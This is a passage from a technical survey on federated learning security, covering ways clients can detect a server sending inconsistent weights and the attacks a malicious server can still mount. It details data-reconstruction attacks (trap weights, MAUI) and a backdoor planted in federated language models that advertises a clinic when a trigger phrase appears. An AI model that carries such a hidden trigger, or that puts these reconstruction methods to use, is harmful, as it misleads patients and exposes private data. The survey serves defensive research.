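A client that relies on one server for all its messages has no independent source to check the model against. *RLSA-PFL* (Sultan, Bo and colleagues, 2025) adds several intermediate servers, which separate cloud companies could run. The protocol also appears under the title *Setup Once, Secure Always*.

The main server sends the weights θ directly to the clients. It also chooses a random key s and computes two short values:

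R = H(θ) + s

S = MACₛ(θ)

The message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag computed from the weights and the key. The main server signs both values and sends them to the intermediate servers, which forward them to the clients. Each client hashes its own copy of the weights, subtracts the result from R to recover s, and recomputes the tag. If its tag differs from S, or if the intermediate servers forwarded different versions of S, the client stops taking part.

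The protocol needs at least one honest intermediate server and two honest clients. An honest intermediate server forwards the same values to everyone, so a client with different weights would recover the wrong key and compute a different tag. MACs are normally designed to stop people who do not know the key, but here the main server chooses it. The protocol therefore needs a MAC for which nobody can find two different models with the same tag, even by choosing the keys. HMAC with SHA-256, a common choice, has this property, but some other MACs do not.

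*Flamingo*'s masks prevent the server from benefiting from model inconsistency, but only the *RLSA-PFL* check lets clients detect that their models differ. Sultan and colleagues nevertheless list *Flamingo* as another protocol that detects model inconsistency.

*Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (Xu, Zheng and Hua, 2025) replaces the single server with three and assumes that at most one is malicious. Each client splits its update into three shares and gives each server two of them, so two servers hold each share but no server can read the update alone. After combining the clients' updates, each server calculates the next model and sends a hash of it to the others. The servers stop if any of the hashes differ. A malicious server can alter its own copies of the shares, but the honest servers can get correct copies from each other, so the tampering produces mismatched hashes.

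This comparison covers only the models that the servers hold, so a client that downloaded its copy from the malicious server alone could still receive altered weights. Since clients in this system already send shares to all three servers, they could also ask each one for the hash. The two honest servers would return the same hash, and a client with altered weights would see that the hash of its own copy was different.

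The hashes add almost no traffic or running time. In a test on MNIST, the full set of protections against a malicious server raised the traffic between servers from 75 to 201 megabytes per round and the running time from about 8 to 28 seconds, but most of the increase came from other checks. It is probably harder to find independent organisations to run the extra servers, and to be confident that they will not collude, than to handle the added traffic and running time.

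### Comparing weights that clients cannot see

*NOMAI* (Sun, Sadia and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) organises clients into committees instead of adding servers, because real federated learning systems usually have a single operator. It also keeps the weights secret from the clients, since a company may consider its model valuable property. Clients cannot hash weights they never see, so they need a way to compare hidden values.

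The members of each committee hold secret shares of the weights, and only a large enough group of them could combine their shares to recover the weights. Members can still calculate with their shares. For example, subtracting shares of one number from shares of another gives them shares of the difference. With more elaborate operations of this kind, a committee can compute gradients on clients' data without seeing the data or the weights.

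The server gives each committee its shares at the start of a round, and a malicious server could give different committees different weights. To check for this, each committee adds fresh randomness to its shares and passes them to a designated main committee. For each weight, the main committee subtracts the first committee's value from every other committee's, which gives the differences δ₂, δ₃ and so on up to δ_c for c committees. It then multiplies each difference by a random number and adds the results:

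Δ = r₂δ₂ + r₃δ₃ + … + r_cδ_c

The committee does this entirely on shares, so its members do not see the weights or the differences. If all the committees have the same weights, every difference is zero and so is Δ.

The random multipliers stop the differences from cancelling. Suppose three committees hold the values 10, 13 and 7 for the same weight. The differences from the first committee are 3 and −3, which add to zero, so a plain sum would not reveal the cheating. With multipliers of 4 and 9, the result is 12 − 27 = −15. The server would escape detection only if the two multipliers were equal. *NOMAI* uses arithmetic that wraps at 2⁶¹ − 1, so the chance of equal multipliers is about one in 2.3 × 10¹⁸, as long as the server could not predict them when it distributed the weights.

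The members then check whether Δ is zero without revealing its value. Each member publishes g^share, where g is a fixed public element of a mathematical group. The members combine these values to get g^Δ, which is the group's identity element (the equivalent of 1) if Δ is zero. Δ stays hidden as long as nobody can compute it from g^Δ. A separate test checks that the shares from each committee are consistent with one another, and the protocol stops if either test fails.

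The check depends on every committee having enough honest members. To prevent the server from choosing the members, *NOMAI* assigns them using random numbers from a public source, such as the one run by the US standards agency NIST. The main version also requires every selected client to stay online for the whole training step. Committees can include spare members in case some drop out.

Sun and colleagues report that the system can support more than a million clients. In the version for malicious servers, each client needed less than 0.7 seconds of computation per training step on MNIST, but that model had only about 500 weights. The largest model they tested had about 1.07 million, far below the practical limit for phones. Because the weights are secret, clients can verify that every committee has the same weights but cannot inspect them for signs of tampering.

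### Knowing which key belongs to whom

Signed hashes and weight-dependent masks are useful only if clients have one another's real public keys, which they also use to derive the shared secrets behind the masks. With false keys, the server could impersonate the rest of the cohort to one client and unmask its update, as described earlier, whatever weights the others had. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that both of their methods need a trusted source of keys, and that preventing model inconsistency is considerably harder without one.

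*Flamingo* relies on an outside directory, such as a public ledger of users' keys. In *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, Rajabi and Toorani (2026) instead have the server commit to the keys. They designed their protocol for hospitals that train a model on EEG data, which record the brain's electrical activity.

In the version for malicious servers, the hospitals register their public keys and the server arranges them in a Merkle tree. Whenever the server sends a hospital its neighbours' keys, it attaches a Merkle proof for each one, and the hospital stops if a proof fails. With n hospitals, each proof contains about log₂ n hashes. The largest experiment had 70 simulated hospitals, so a proof would need seven hashes, or 224 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes. Once a hospital has the original root, the server cannot send it a false key without the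 proof failing.

The protocol also makes it harder for the server to lie about which hospitals have dropped out. Hospitals sign messages about which of their neighbours are taking part. A hospital releases the shares needed to remove masks only after it receives enough signed acknowledgements from its neighbours.

But none of these checks covers the weights, so the server could still send the hospitals different models. Since neighbouring hospitals already derive their masks from shared secrets, they could include the model's hash in that derivation, as *Flamingo* does.

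The Merkle tree is also only as reliable as the keys in it. Rajabi and Toorani assume that registration is honest. If the server entered a false key for a hospital during registration, the proofs for that key would still be valid. The hospitals also need to know that they all have the same root, because a server can build two trees of keys just as it can issue two hashes of a model. Seventy hospitals could read the root to one another over the telephone, or exchange their keys directly without relying on the server, but thousands of phones that have never been in contact would need somewhere other than the server to look up the root.

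## Public ledgers as a shared record of the model

Phones in a cohort cannot contact one another to compare models, but they can all read a public ledger, an append-only record open to anyone. If the server has to publish a hash of each round's model there, every phone can hash its own copy and compare the result with the same entry.

Checks inside the aggregation protocol, such as masks that cancel only when clients' weights match, cover only the clients whose updates are summed together. A ledger also covers clients in other cohorts and rounds. Two phones that trained a month apart can check the models they received against the same history without knowing about each other.

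People outside the federation can read the ledger too. If the server publishes the weights along with their hashes, researchers and regulators can test every model it announced. If it publishes only hashes, they can still identify a model that a client gives them later. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, the 2019 survey of the field, raises the possibility of a "trusted-but-verified" server. Such a server could cheat, but people would very probably find out, and its operator would risk its reputation, money or legal standing. A permanent public record is one way to provide evidence of cheating.

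The record can be small. An entry needs the task name, the round number, a hash that covers the weights and training instructions, and the server's signature. Each entry takes about 200 bytes, so the record of a 10,000-round training run takes about 2 megabytes.

### What a client has to check

A ledger protects a client only if the client uses it correctly in every round:

1. The client downloads the weights and the training instructions.
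2. It hashes exactly the bytes that it will load into the training program. If it checks one file and then loads another, the server can supply an honest file for the check and an altered one for training.
3. It obtains the ledger entry for this task and this round. A client that asked only whether its hash appeared somewhere in the ledger would accept a model from an old round or a different task.
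4. It verifies an inclusion proof, which is evidence that the entry really is in the ledger.
5. It compares its own hash with the one in the entry, and refuses to train if they differ or if the proof is missing.

The last step has to cover missing proofs because the server could otherwise avoid the check by blocking access to the ledger.

The client can receive the proof through the server, without a private connection to the ledger. The ledger's operator signs the value that the proof leads to, so the client will notice if the server alters the proof. To check the signature, the client needs only the operator's public key, which developers can build into the client software.

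### Append-only logs

Most methods for keeping such a record trustworthy come from Certificate Transparency, a system for detecting false website certificates. A browser trusts a website's public key because a certificate authority has signed a statement that the key belongs to that site. Attackers who deceive or break into an authority can obtain a certificate for someone else's site. Google engineers therefore proposed that authorities enter their certificates in public logs, where website owners can look for ones they never requested. The first standard appeared in 2013, and major browsers now expect evidence that a certificate is in such logs.

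The log is a Merkle tree like the one described earlier for a model's blocks, except that each leaf is the hash of an entry and new leaves go on the right. After adding entries, the operator signs a tree head, which contains the root, the number of entries and the time.

Suppose a log holds four entries, whose hashes are a, b, c and d. Its root is

R₄ = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

The operator then adds two more, e and f, and the root becomes

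R₆ = H(R₄, H(e, f))

To prove to a client that c is in the new log, the operator sends d, H(a, b) and H(e, f), from which the client can compute R₆. In a log with a million entries, an inclusion proof takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Someone who saved R₄ and now receives R₆ needs one more value, H(e, f), which they combine with R₄ to check that the result is R₆. If the operator had changed c in the meantime, the first four entries would no longer produce R₄, and the operator could not feasibly find a value that made the check succeed. Other log sizes need more hashes, but the number grows only logarithmically with the number of entries.

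Neither kind of proof shows that a round has only one entry. A server could log both the correct model and an altered one for round 7, and send each client a valid inclusion proof for the model it received. A phone that checked a single proof would miss the second entry, though someone who read the whole log would find it.

A second structure, the verifiable map, closes this gap. It is a Merkle tree with a fixed place for every possible key, which means 2²⁵⁶ places if the keys are SHA-256 hashes. Almost all the places are empty and share a default value, so the operator only has to compute the branches that contain something. In *Verifiable Auditing of Access to Confidential Data*, Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues (2018) use a verifiable map in a system that lets people check who has requested their telephone or medical records. They built one version with Trillian, open-source software that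 generalises Certificate Transparency and can combine a log with a verifiable map.

For federated learning, the key could be a hash of the task name and round number. A map with a given root then has exactly one model for round 7. The operator could replace that model and publish a new root, but the log records every change to the map, and auditors can replay the changes to find the replacement. Clients in a round should therefore all check against the same root to be sure they have the same weights.

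### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest operator can also keep two versions of the entire log, which is called a split view. It signs one tree head for client A and another for client B, and each client's proofs verify against the head it received. If the server runs the log or colludes with whoever does, clients still have to compare what they received, but with tree heads instead of models.

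Comparing tree heads is easier, however, because a single head covers the whole history of every task in the log, and people can compare heads long after the round is over. If A and B have seen different entries for round 7, no later root is consistent with both, so the operator has to keep showing them separate versions of the log permanently. Anyone who obtains two signed heads that contradict each other has, as Hicks and colleagues put it, "evidence to implicate the log server". They assume that operators will not show different views because users and auditors could detect it, which is reasonable only if users and auditors compare what they receive.

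Readers can compare heads by passing them to one another, which engineers call gossip. Phones could do this indirectly if each fetched the latest head from several independent websites. A phone that compares heads only after uploading its update can expose the operator but cannot take the update back. The operator can also easily keep a phone on a separate version of the ledger if the phone joins one round and never checks again.

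Witnesses can prevent a split view before clients rely on it. A witness is an independent organisation that remembers the last tree head it signed. When the operator presents a new head, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs only if the proof shows that the new log extends the old one. Clients accept a head only if enough witnesses have signed it.

Suppose there are five witnesses. If clients require three signatures, one dishonest witness is enough for a split view, because it can sign one head with two honest witnesses and another head with the other two. If clients require four, any two sets of signers share at least three witnesses, so a split view would need at least three dishonest witnesses. Requiring four also makes interruptions more likely, since training stops whenever two witnesses are offline.

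Witnesses check only how the log grows. They store one tree head and compute a few hashes per check, which is little enough work for universities, charities or rival companies to take on. They don't need to see the weights, and their signatures are not evidence that a model is safe.

The same structures can also hold clients' public keys. Hicks and colleagues mention CONIKS, a system in which users monitor the keys listed under their own names. Such a log could give thousands of phones the common root they need before they can trust a key directory.

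### Logs and blockchains compared

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers, called nodes, maintain jointly. They use a consensus protocol to agree on each new block of entries, whereas a transparency log has one operator and relies on others to watch it.

How much trust a blockchain removes depends on who runs its nodes. Hicks and colleagues also built their system on Hyperledger Fabric, blockchain software for groups of known organisations. As long as Fabric's ordering service maintains consensus, there is only one version of the ledger. If consensus fails and the chain splits, both branches are visible. Independent nodes therefore provide much the same protection as independent witnesses, but if one company runs all the nodes, the blockchain is no more trustworthy than a log without witnesses. A phone cannot store the whole chain, so it has to check the signatures of enough nodes on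 each block. If it asks only one node, that node can give it a false answer.

The delay from consensus is usually short enough for training. *Fantastyc* (Boitier, Del Pozzo and colleagues, 2024) cites an average delay of 3.45 seconds for Tendermint, a widely used consensus protocol, with 128 honest nodes. A run of 10,000 rounds over ten days allows 86 seconds per round, so this delay would take up about 4% of the time.

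A transparency log can be faster because only one operator has to act, although collecting witnesses' signatures adds some delay. Operators of traditional certificate logs commonly have up to 24 hours to add a certificate, and they give the certificate authority a signed promise in the meantime. A promise isn't enough for federated learning, because clients would upload their updates before anyone could tell whether the operator had kept it. The operator would have to add each round's entry before the round begins.

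The storage and fees each round requires depend mainly on whether the ledger holds the model or only its hash. Every node keeps a copy of a blockchain, and public blockchains charge a fee for each transaction. Storing an 80-megabyte model in each of 500 rounds on 100 nodes would take 4 terabytes, while storing 32-byte hashes would take 1.6 megabytes. According to Boitier and colleagues, Biscotti, an earlier system that puts the model itself on the chain, can handle only models with thousands of parameters.

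If the ledger only has to hold one hash per round from one server, a log with witnesses seems the better choice. Consensus is more useful when several parties write to the ledger and must agree on the order of their entries, for example when a group of servers has to decide which clients' updates to count.

### Why every client must check before uploading

If only a few clients check the ledger at random, the server can make their checks almost useless because it decides which version of the model to publish.

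Suppose a cohort has 101 clients and the server uses gradient suppression to isolate one of them. The target receives the unaltered weights, and the other 100 receive altered weights that make their gradients zero. Each client has a 1% chance of checking the ledger.

| Weights in the ledger | Clients whose copies differ from the ledger | Chance that at least one notices |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | The 100 non-targets | 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% |
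| Altered | The target | 1% |

A server that wants to avoid detection will publish the altered weights. Outsiders who test them might notice that the model no longer works. But in the canary-gradient attack, the version for the non-targets works almost normally, so publishing it would attract little attention.

Even the 63% figure overstates the protection. If the server publishes the honest weights and one non-target notices the mismatch and refuses to train, the server can treat that client as a dropout. The sum then consists of the target's update and 99 zeros, so the server still learns the update. If the aggregation protocol requires at least 68 surviving clients, 34 would have to refuse before the attack failed, but only about one will if each has a 1% chance of checking.

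If every client checks before uploading, both versions of the attack fail. When the ledger lists the honest weights, all 100 non-targets refuse to upload, which leaves too few clients for the protocol to reveal a sum. When it lists the altered weights, the target refuses and the server receives only zeros. A server that publishes the altered weights can still read the update of a target that doesn't check, so if half the clients check, the attack succeeds half the time.

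Random checks could deter a server that attacks many people. If each client had a 1% chance of checking in any round, and the server isolated 100 different targets, one per round, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them noticed. But if the server carried on after being noticed, it would still read 99 of the 100 updates on average. A recent phone can hash tens of megabytes in a fraction of a second, so checking at random saves little computation compared with checking every round.

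### What existing designs record

Researchers have proposed many ledgers for federated learning, but few record the weights that clients receive, so a paper that mentions a public bulletin board or a blockchain may not address model inconsistency.

Clients need private channels to one another, and setting these up normally means trusting the server to pass on their keys honestly. The 2019 survey suggests distributing the keys through an additional party or a public bulletin board that clients trust not to collude with the server. *Lotto* (2024), a protocol for choosing cohorts fairly, has clients register their keys directly on such a board. *EIFFeL* (2021), which lets clients verify one another's updates, uses a board to register identities so that the server cannot simulate as many clients as it likes. Because these boards are used for keys and identities, a server could send different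 weights to every client without contradicting anything on them.

In *AnoFel* (2023), senders post all messages to the board and recipients collect them there. Clients would therefore all receive the same model if the server posted one for everyone and the board showed everyone the same contents. The paper treats how to build the board as out of scope, but acknowledges that the choice affects running time.

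Other designs record what clients send. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) has clients publish commitments to their updates on an append-only board, such as a blockchain. The server adds proofs that it combined the updates correctly, which it can generate within minutes at the scale tested. Clients sign the training session and round number along with their commitments, so nobody can reuse an old update in a later round. Each number in an update has its own commitment. At a typical size of 32 bytes per commitment, a client with a million-number update would have to publish 32 megabytes of commitments each round, compared with 32 bytes for a hash of the whole model.

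#### One blockchain transaction per round

Boitier and colleagues replace the single server with a group of servers, a majority of which must be honest. Clients send their updates to all the servers, which keep them in shared storage outside the blockchain. Once enough servers have signed an update's hash that at least one signer must be honest, the signatures serve as proof that the update is valid and available. Once per round, the servers write a transaction containing these proofs and the list of clients for the next round. All the servers use the first valid transaction on the chain, so they combine the same updates.

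The paper's overview describes a chain that holds hashes of both updates and models. In the detailed algorithm, however, the only model hash recorded on the chain during training is the starting model's. For later rounds, the servers sign the hash of the new model and send it directly to the clients, who fetch the weights from storage. Someone reading the chain afterwards can tell which updates the servers used, but not exactly which weights a client received.

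Clients in the same round may receive different weights even when every server is honest. Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so the order of operations can matter. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Even a difference that small changes the hash completely. The servers therefore sign any model that differs from their own by no more than a fixed tolerance, ε. This prevents large changes, but a malicious server could still make changes within ε. The experiments did not test whether such changes would be enough for a privacy attack.

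The tests used a 12-megabyte model and 50 clients per round, with machines in up to four regions of the world.

| Number of servers | Time for 500 rounds | Time per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 hours | 24 seconds |
| 4 | 5 hours | 36 seconds |
| 16 | 13 hours | 94 seconds |

Most of the added time comes from the servers sending each other large files, not from the blockchain. Adding a block took the same time for a 12-megabyte model as for a 6-kilobyte one, because the chain holds only hashes and signatures. With 16 servers, the practical limit in their set-up, the researchers cut the best time for a round from 96 seconds to 20 by substituting the smaller model.

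The servers in this design see individual updates, as does the server in the design by Lesaignoux and colleagues, so a dishonest server does not need to use model inconsistency to see them. Boitier and colleagues ask clients to disguise their training images by blending several together and flipping the signs of some values. The ledger itself protects the correctness of the model but not the privacy of the updates.

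#### A majority vote on the model's hash

A design for connected devices by Kalapaaking, Khalil and colleagues (2023) comes closer to a public record of the weights. Their example is a group of warehouses that use cameras to sort boxes of clothing. A computer in each warehouse trains a model and sends it to every node of a blockchain. Each node combines the models inside an enclave, a protected area of the processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner. The enclaves use Intel's SGX technology, which also signs a statement about the result.

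The nodes check these statements and compare the hashes of their results. If a majority of nodes get the same hash, they add that model to the chain, and the warehouses can check the copy they receive against it. Because the hashes must match exactly, honest nodes must add numbers in the same order and with the same rounding. Otherwise, their hashes could differ and prevent a majority even when their models are nearly identical.

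In a simulation, adding the model to the chain took about 100 milliseconds with 5 nodes and 230 with 20, and verifying it took 60 to 180 milliseconds. SGX added an average of about 1.3 seconds to the aggregation step. These times are short, but the chain holds the whole model. The largest network in the experiments, VGG-16, has about 138 million parameters. At four bytes per parameter, each node would store another 552 megabytes per round, or 276 gigabytes after 500 rounds.

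#### Chains of hashes on the client

A hash chain resembles a blockchain but need not be public. Gu, Naraparaju and Zhao (2024), in *Enhancing Data Provenance and Model Transparency in Federated Learning Systems*, have each client keep a chain in its own MySQL database. After each pass through its training data, the client hashes its current weights together with the previous hash:

hₜ = SHA-256(wₜ ‖ hₜ₋₁)

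An auditor who repeats the client's training exactly should get the same hashes, and any difference in an early step changes all the later hashes.

The chain records the models that the client produced, not the weights that the server sent, and other clients cannot read it. Anyone who controls the database, including the client, can change an old model and recompute every later hash, so the chain is evidence against tampering only if another party already holds one of those hashes. Periodically publishing the latest hash in a ledger would solve this. If clients also added each model they received to the chain, they would have a dated record to compare with the server's entries.

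Gu and colleagues measured the added training time in a simulation on one machine. With ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, the hashes added about 3% to training time on two of three datasets and 44% on the third, where training was short. Saving the full weights at every step doubled the training time on the first two datasets and multiplied it by 13.5 on the third.

### When clients rightly hold different weights

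A ledger that records one model per round is useful only if every client should have that model. Suimon and colleagues noted that this is not the case in asynchronous or personalised training.

In asynchronous training, slow clients may still be working on version 40 while faster ones have moved on to version 42, so their hashes can differ even if the server is honest. Instead of comparing hashes with each other, each client could check that its weights match one of the versions in the ledger. This prevents the server from giving one client a secret model, because it has to publish every version where others can inspect it.

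Checking that a model appears in a public ledger is a weaker test than checking that all clients received the same model, because the server can choose which published version each client receives. It could publish weights altered for gradient suppression as version 41 and the honest weights as version 42, then send version 42 only to its target and version 41 to the other clients. Every client would find its model in the ledger, and the sum of the updates would still reveal the target's update. Outsiders would find the models in a canary-gradient attack harder to spot than the weights altered for gradient suppression.

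Clients can limit the server's choice by accepting only the newest version when they join. The server could get around this by controlling when it admits each client and when it publishes a new version. A stronger rule would add together only updates from clients that hold the same version. Masks that depend on the weights, as in *Flamingo*, could enforce this within each group. But each update would then be hidden among fewer others. If 100 clients are spread evenly over five versions, each sum contains 20 updates instead of 100.

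With personalised training, the published set may contain a separate model for every client. A client then learns almost nothing by checking that its model is in the set, because the server can publish whatever model it wants to give a client it is targeting. The entry still commits the server to what it sent, so an auditor could examine the model later. Publishing the weights could also expose the client, because a model adapted to someone's data may reveal something about that data. The server would have to publish a hiding commitment instead, so outsiders could not inspect the model without the client's help.

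Some personalised systems divide the model into shared layers, which all clients train together, and personal layers, which stay on the device. Clients could check the shared layers against the ledger, but this is not enough if the server also supplies the personal layers. During training, error information passes backwards through the personal layers to the shared layers below. If the server gives every client except the target a personal layer whose neurons never activate, no error information gets through, and those clients' gradients for the shared layers are zero. The server could then isolate the target's update even though the shared weights match the ledger on every device. Clients can prevent this by creating the personal layers themselves.

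## Harmful weights sent identically to every client

A client can check its weights against a public ledger to confirm that they match the copy everyone else can see, but this check does not show whether the weights are safe to train on. A malicious server can often read clients' data, or change how the finished model behaves, by sending the same harmful model to the whole cohort.

### Consistency and integrity

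Weights are consistent if every client in the cohort holds the same ones. They have integrity if an honest server following the agreed procedure would have produced them. In FedSGD, integrity means that training began from the agreed starting weights and that the server computed every later version by applying the usual update rule to gradients sent by real clients. Suimon and colleagues also separate inconsistency checks from integrity checks and point out that inconsistency checks cannot detect a modified model sent to every client.

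Equality checks can't detect a harmful model if the server sends the same one to every client. Suppose a server has trained honestly for 39 rounds. For round 40, it replaces the real model with an altered one that makes training data easy to extract. It publishes the altered model's hash in the ledger and sends the model to 1,000 phones. Each phone hashes its copy, finds the matching entry and trains. If the phones use masks that depend on the weights, the masks cancel because every phone has the same weights. The server extracts what it can from the sum of the phones' updates, discards the sum and publishes the real model for round 41.

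If the server has to publish the weights as well as the hash, researchers can examine the altered model later, though they would still need to recognise it as harmful.

### Reading individual images from a sum

*Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that works even when the server sees only the sum of many clients' updates. The server adds an extra layer at the front of the network. All the neurons in this layer measure the same quantity, such as an image's average brightness, but each activates only above a different threshold.

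Suppose clients A, B and C each train on one image, with brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

| Neuron activates above | Images that contribute to its gradient |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | A, B and C |
| 0.4 | B and C |
| 0.7 | C |

The server subtracts the second neuron's gradient from the first's, which leaves only A's contribution. It then divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient, as in the earlier two-pixel example, to recover A's image. The subtraction works because the next layer applies the same weights to all these neurons' outputs, so each image contributes the same amount to the gradient of every neuron it activates.

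The server can recover an image if no other image falls in the same brightness range. If 64 images fall at random into 128 equally likely ranges, each has about a 61% chance of being alone in its range, so the server can expect to recover about 39. Fowl and colleagues got a similar result when they put 128 such neurons in front of ResNet-18 and computed one gradient from 64 ImageNet images. For 42 of the images, the reconstruction was closer to the original than to any other test image of the same kind. With 512 neurons in a language model, they recovered 110 of 128 sentences perfectly.

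Adding more clients does not fully protect anyone. A server that wants only one image can use a single very narrow range, which adds about 1% to the size of ResNet-18. Fowl and colleagues recovered one image exactly from the average gradient of 16,384 images. They conclude that secure aggregation then offers only "secure shuffling", meaning that the server obtains private data but does not learn whose it is unless the data itself identifies the owner.

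A client that knows the expected architecture would notice an extra layer. However, some networks for text and tabular data already contain suitable layers, so the server needs to change only their weights. The server can also include such a layer in the agreed design, let the layer train normally for many rounds, and send the harmful weights later.

Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021), in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, used less conspicuous changes, which they call trap weights. For each neuron in a layer, the server makes a random half of the weights negative and the other half positive, then shrinks the positive ones slightly (1% gave the best results for ImageNet). A typical image then produces a total just below zero, so the neuron stays inactive. Occasionally an image is bright where the weights are positive and activates the neuron. If no other image in the batch does so,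 the server can read that image from the neuron's gradient.

Trap weights exposed 45.7% of the images in ImageNet batches of 100 with 1,000 neurons, and 57.9% with 3,000. In a test on film reviews with 1,000 neurons, the server recovered 65.4% of the texts. But ordinary random weights, which an honest server might use in the first round, exposed about 22% of the images and 25% of the reviews. Integrity therefore doesn't guarantee privacy, although it does stop the server from making the leak worse.

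Trap weights work much less well on summed gradients. When the researchers averaged the gradients from 20 batches of MNIST digits, the share they could recover fell from 54% to 2%. They suggest a server could get around this by sending trap weights to one target client and using gradient suppression on the others. Clients would block that combination if they checked whether they all received the same weights, so consistency checks are still useful even though they can't detect a harmful model sent to everyone.

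### Harmful weights that come from real training

Many federations now start from a model that the server has trained on public data. The server freezes most of the model, and the clients train only the last few layers. This should make attacks harder, because clients no longer send gradients for the early layers, which carry the clearest traces of the input.

Dabholkar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *MAUI*, showed that a server can still reconstruct images in this setting. The frozen part of the model turns each image into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the clients train the layers that follow. The server prepares both parts before the clients start:

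1. It trains the frozen part to ignore tiny changes to an image. As a side effect, images that look different get clearly different representations, so a representation points back to one recognisable image.
2. It trains the first of the later layers with an added penalty that encourages each neuron to activate for only one image in a batch.

When a client returns its gradient, the server divides the weight gradients by the bias gradients to get individual representations. It then searches for an image that produces each one.

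With 512 neurons, the server extracted 26 to 37% of the representations from batches of 512 CIFAR-10 images, and about 80% from batches of 8. The reconstructed images scored 40 to 120% higher on PSNR, a standard measure of how closely two images match, than those from earlier attacks without obviously handcrafted weights. The server needs public data that at least loosely resembles the clients' data. A model trained on ImageNet photographs worked well on celebrity portraits.

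The tests used one client's gradient at a time. When every client has the same weights, summing FedSGD gradients from 64 clients with 8 images each has the same effect as using one batch of 512 images, so secure aggregation would make the server's attack less successful but wouldn't prevent it. A larger cohort would give more protection. Each neuron can expose at most one image, so 512 neurons could expose no more than 6.4% of the images from 1,000 clients with 8 each.

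### Backdoors in the finished model

A server that sends every client the same weights can also control what the model does after training. One way is to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in language models that answered medical, mental health and legal questions. When a patient's question ended with a request such as "Can you suggest a clinic?", the model gave a plausible answer that advertised a particular clinic. It answered other questions normally.

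The server follows the protocol until the last round, because further honest training would weaken a backdoor planted earlier. In some earlier rounds, it infers from the clients' updates which words probably appeared in their data. It gives these words to another language model, which writes realistic questions and answers, some with the trigger and the advertisement. The server then trains the final model on this material for a few minutes and sends the result to every client.

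The recovered words matter because other training material gave worse results. The researchers compared several sources using Llama 3.1 8B, a medical dataset and four clients. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rated the answers out of 10.

| Material used to plant the backdoor | Attack success | Rating for ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | – | 7.69 |
| Invented by a language model | 93% | 4.67 |
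| A different public medical dataset | 32% | 5.75 |
| Written from words recovered from updates | 95% | 7.41 |
| The clients' real data | 95% | 7.47 |

In some tests, the server needed to analyse only 5% of the updates. The attack still succeeded 98 to 100% of the time under secure aggregation, when the server could see only sums of updates. However, these federations had only four or six clients, and a sum over thousands would probably reveal less about any one client's vocabulary. Success fell to 84 to 92% when users worded the request differently from the trigger the server had trained on.

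Recording the final model's hash in a ledger would not prevent any of this, and publishing the weights would help only if testers thought to ask the model for a clinic.

Clients can weaken the backdoor by training the model further on their own data before using it. In the test below, each step used five question-and-answer pairs.

| Extra training steps | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 5 | 87% |
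| 10 | 85% |
| 20 | 80% |
| 40 | 42% |
| 60 | 15% |
| 100 | 8% |

A hospital with 500 suitable examples could therefore remove most of the backdoor's effect by training the model on them. Just 20 training steps would not be enough, since the backdoor still worked four times out of five after that many. The defence also does not help someone who receives the finished model and has no data to train it on.

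Clients could instead check how much the model has changed since the previous round. Zhu and colleagues measured the change in the first five and last five layers and compared it with 20 earlier changes. The backdoor made the final change 2.9 times the usual size on the medical dataset and 2.4 times on the mental health one, so a simple limit would have caught it. But a server that knows about the limit can penalize large changes while it plants the backdoor, or make its earlier changes larger so the last one does not stand out. The researchers suggest both methods but did not test them.

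### Inspecting weights and adding noise

Clients could also look for signs of tampering in the weights. In the attack by Fowl and colleagues, every neuron in the extra layer has the same weights and only the biases differ, which would be extremely unlikely in a trained network. A client can detect this by computing the rank of the layer's weight matrix (the number of linearly independent rows), which is 1 in this attack. However, the server can raise the rank by randomising a few weights or adding some ordinary neurons, and this barely weakens the attack. Fowl and colleagues do not believe that clients can defend themselves this way.

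Dabholkar and colleagues tried a more general test, which sorts a layer's weights into bins one millionth wide and scores, from 0 to 1, how evenly they spread across the bins. Normally trained layers scored above 0.99, and the handcrafted layers from earlier attacks scored below 0.5. The test did not flag MAUI, whose weights are trained and resemble those of a normal layer. A different test, such as those proposed in *Hear No Evil*, might do better, but a server operator who knows which test clients use could train the weights to pass it.

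Inspection also requires the whole model. Suimon and colleagues note that a client that receives only part of it cannot check the rest.

A client that cannot tell whether the weights are harmful can still add random noise to its update. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (Gilbert, 2022) proposes increasing the noise in proportion to the number of clients, since much of it cancels out in the average. It is hard to find an amount that hides the data and still leaves a useful model. In differential privacy, ε measures the protection, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. On CIFAR-10 batches of 8, the MAUI attack still recovered a quarter to a half of the images at ε = 1,000. It failed at ε = 10, but Dabholkar and colleagues say that much noise makes the trained model unacceptably poor.

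Noise is even less useful against backdoors, because the server plants them after receiving the updates. In the medical test, light noise cut the honest model's rating from 7.69 to 3.69, and the attack on the noisy version still succeeded every time.

### Revealing only entries with enough contributors

Most of the privacy attacks depend on positions in the sum where only one client has a non-zero value. Suimon and colleagues' protocol, per-element secure aggregation, hides any position to which fewer than a set number of clients contributed. It builds on *Flamingo* and adds a task for the decryptors, who help the server remove masks.

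Each client adds an extra mask to its update, but only at positions where the update is nonzero. It also sends the server a list of those positions, which the server forwards to the decryptors. The decryptors count the contributors at each position and release the extra masks only where the count reaches the threshold. In *Flamingo*, decryptors help the server rebuild the short seeds that generate the masks. Here they must send the mask values themselves, because a seed would let the server unmask every position.

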